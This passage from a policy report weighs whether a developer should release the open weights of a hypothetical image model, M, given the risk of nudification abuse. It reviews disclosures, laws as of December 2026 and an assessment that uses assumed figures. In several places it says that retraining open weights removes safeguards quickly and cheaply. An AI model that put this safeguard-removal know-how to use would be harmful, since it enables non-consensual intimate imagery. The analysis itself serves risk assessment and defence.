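To enforce its licence, the developer has to show that a tool runs on M or a derivative of it. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether one model descends from another, based on their weights. These tests could identify a derivative of M even under a generic file name, but the developer would need a copy of the derivative, which the owner of a nudification website won't provide.

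The developer can also take down its own download page, which makes the model harder to find, or publish a safer successor. Hobbyists largely abandoned the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.x, so a safer M 2 would have to be clearly better at something honest users want. Even then, it would mainly draw new tutorials and software away from the old model, and abusers would keep their copies.

### What developers disclose

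Few developers report taking even the early steps. The table lists what Kamachee and colleagues found when they checked ten families of open video models.

| Measure | Model families for which developers mention it |
|---|---|
| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 |
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 of 10 |
| Tests for sexual content | 2 of 10 |
| Tests for sexual content after further training | 0 of 10 |
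| Post-training safeguards | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |

These counts overstate how much developers disclosed. One of the two mentions of filtering and one of the two mentions of tests come from an email in which CogVideoX's developers said only that the procedures existed. The other mention of filtering is a single sentence in Alibaba's report on Wan. Only the report on Cosmos, Nvidia's model family, devotes a paragraph or more to tests for sexual content.

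Licence prohibitions are the most common measure and also the weakest. Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibits NCII in two sections, yet that model had the largest share of sexual results on Reddit. The search covered only reports in English, so it may have missed some measures. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that companies stay silent about their safeguards because describing them attracts criticism that silent competitors avoid.

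The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, but not for image-based sexual abuse. Companies address this abuse in usage policies and in reports on particular products, such as OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5. These policies and reports can contain serious safeguards, but they rarely commit a company in advance to withholding a model.

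Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI reported trying to retrain it for biological and cyber harm. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported this kind of test before release. Developers of image models could use the same method to test for adult nudity without making pictures of real people.

Black Forest Labs comes closest to the procedure described here, since it says the outside tests of FLUX.2 informed its decision to release. But in that account it doesn't specify any result that would have stopped the release.

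### What outside frameworks ask

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, advised against restricting open weights on the evidence then available. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act if a model crossed them. The executive order that commissioned this work defined the models to be assessed as having at least tens of billions of parameters, which excluded Stable Diffusion. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan in July 2025.

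Waiting for evidence was reasonable for a government that could regulate the next model. It is less useful to M's developer, who cannot act on evidence that arrives after people have downloaded M.

The Safety by Design commitments, which Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published in April 2024, fit M better. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Civitai agreed to keep CSAM out of their training data and to assess their own models before hosting them, for example through red-teaming or phased deployment. The commitments are voluntary. They concern children, so a company could honour all of them and still publish a model that undresses adults. But filtering sexual content and testing in phases would also protect adults, and M's developer could extend the same promises to them.

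The EU code is the most demanding, but little of it would bind M. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories must document their general-purpose models, except free and open-source ones that pose no systemic risk. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose such a risk, a limit already in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than an image generator normally needs. The safety chapter's four named risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. M's developer can borrow the code's division of responsibilities but should look to the law itself for duties on intimate images.

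### The law in December 2026

The EU's new ban matters most to a model developer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two kinds of AI system to the AI Act's prohibited practices: those that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and those that make CSAM. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

A company that supplies a system breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. In its briefing *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss likewise interprets the ban as covering more than purpose-built nudification apps.

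For open weights, much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Switching off a separate filter hardly seems significant, but retraining a model to restore what its developer removed might be. If regulators take that view, M's developer could not rely on filters alone and would need safeguards in the weights or the training data. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The way a system was released, "such as open-source releases", is also a factor in deciding what corrections a company should make after reports of misuse.

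Whether publishing weights counts as supplying a "system" is less clear. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital-rights site, points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open source does not cover forbidden practices, but that the ban may not apply to bare weights in the same way as to a finished app. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). Even if the ban does not cover weights, M's developer would gain little while it also runs M as a hosted service, which is plainly a system.

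Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. Jarovsky also describes a separate duty to mark AI-generated pictures in a form that software can read. Black Forest Labs adds such marks on its hosted services, but for its open models it can only point other developers to the standard.

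The regulation bans only "deployers" from using these systems, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. This contradicts Alexandersson, who writes that the ban covers private individuals. A man who makes a fake of his neighbour at home is more likely to face national criminal law.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to people who publish or threaten to publish intimate images and to platforms, which since May 2026 have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act imposes no duty on a company for training a model or publishing its weights. Arkansas Act 827, the 2025 law, does apply to developers. It requires "reasonable safeguards" to be "in place", but it is unclear whether a safeguard that users can remove counts. M's best evidence of compliance would be its dated test reports.

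The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) guides police on Britain's new offences covering nudification tools, in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The offences depend on a tool's purpose, so the seller of a nudification app, or of a derivative model built for that use, faces far more legal risk than the developer of a general-purpose model.

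| Law | What it means for M's developer | Whom else it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Reasonable safeguards for M as a system; unclear for weights alone | Suppliers of nudification tools, and professional users who set out to make this material |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | No duty for releasing a model | People who publish or threaten to publish images, and platforms |
| Arkansas Act 827 | A lawsuit if M lacks reasonable safeguards | Companies that provide image generators |
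| British offences on tools | Little risk unless M is made for fake intimate images | Makers and suppliers of such tools |
| British defence for testers | Permission to test, once it is in operation | Authorised testers |

Lawful testing for CSAM remains difficult everywhere. The EU regulation's preamble mentions red-teaming to check compliance with the ban, but the regulation exempts such work only where the member state's law provides a "without right" defence. Britain's defence was not yet in operation when Mai and colleagues wrote, and the United States has no federal equivalent. The developer therefore needs legal advice for each country where its testers work, even if it will publish M worldwide on the same day.

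### A one-page assessment for Model M

The developer could put its conclusion on one page. All the values and results below are assumed.

| Item | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Decision | Offer M as a hosted service, keep the weights private, and decide again on 1 July 2027 |
| Added adult victims | 1,580 a year with open weights (range 160 to 4,700), and 300 a year with hosting |
| Extra harm from open weights | 1,280 victims at 0.1 QALY each, or $12.8 million a year |
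| Extra benefit from open weights | $1.4 million a year, plus research, new tools and the dispersal of power |
| Break-even point | The unpriced benefits would have to be worth $11.4 million a year |
| Limit on M as shipped | No success in 3,000 plain requests to undress someone. Met |
| Limit on M after modification | No more convincing or easier to use than the best open rival after the same retraining. Met |
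| Child abuse material | No known CSAM in the training data, and no failures in lawful proxy tests. Risk after modification unknown |
| Greatest uncertainty | The substitution rate |
| Objections | Statements from two victims' organisations and one group of open-source developers, in full |
| Signatures | The manager who owns the risk, the independent reviewer and the board committee |

The break-even point is lower than the earlier $14.4 million because hosting M would also add some victims, and the developer should not attribute those to releasing the weights. The range for added victims comes from substitution rates of 99% and 70%.

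If 3,000 independent requests all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.1%. The limit on modified versions is relative to rivals because no absolute standard is realistic yet. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of retraining when outsiders attack them. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need minutes and tens of dollars to break it. A limit expressed in training steps would therefore sound stricter than it is.

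M meets both limits but stays hosted, because the tests don't measure whether openness is worth $11.4 million a year. Before July, the developer can ask hospitals, artists and researchers what they tried and failed to do with the hosted version. If many of them have needs that no other open model meets, the case for release becomes stronger.

The developer should also decide now which changes will make it act:

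| Indicator | Trigger (assumed) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that ask hosted M to undress people | More than 1% in a month | Suspend photo editing and review the filters |
| Confirmed victims of images from hosted M | Five in a month | Independent review within two weeks |
| Quality of open rivals | One clearly overtakes M | Recalculate both substitution rates |
| After any release, derivatives of M made for undressing people | 20 new ones in a week | Takedown requests, and no further open release until a review |
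| After any release, nudification tools that carry M's watermark | More than 5% of those tested | Publish the finding and withhold the next model's weights |

The last two responses cannot undo the release of M. They can only limit the spread of its derivatives and change what the company does with its next model.

### Signs that the decision came first

Dates are the easiest to check. If a company announced the release before its testers reported, or set its thresholds after seeing the results, the assessment probably had little influence on the decision. Another sign is that no result would have changed the decision. A reader can ask which finding would have stopped the release, and whether anyone looked for it.

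Biased assumptions are harder to spot, because each may be defensible on its own. An assessor who favours release might assume that 99% of abusers would find another tool but that honest users have no alternative. They might also compare M with the worst rival instead of the best, or test M only with its filters on. Readers should be suspicious when every uncertain figure favours the same decision, and should recalculate the result with one or two of those figures changed to favour the opposite decision.

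Some of these signs also appear in honest work. Black Forest Labs published relative rates and no stopping threshold, but it also had outsiders test unfinished models and disclosed the main gap in their testing. A company seeking only protection from criticism would have had little reason to do so.

An assessment against release deserves the same suspicion. M's developer sells access to the hosted version and would lose customers if anyone could run M at home. The developer could make a refusal to release M look principled by counting all 15,800 cases involving M as added harm, or by assigning no value to research and private use.
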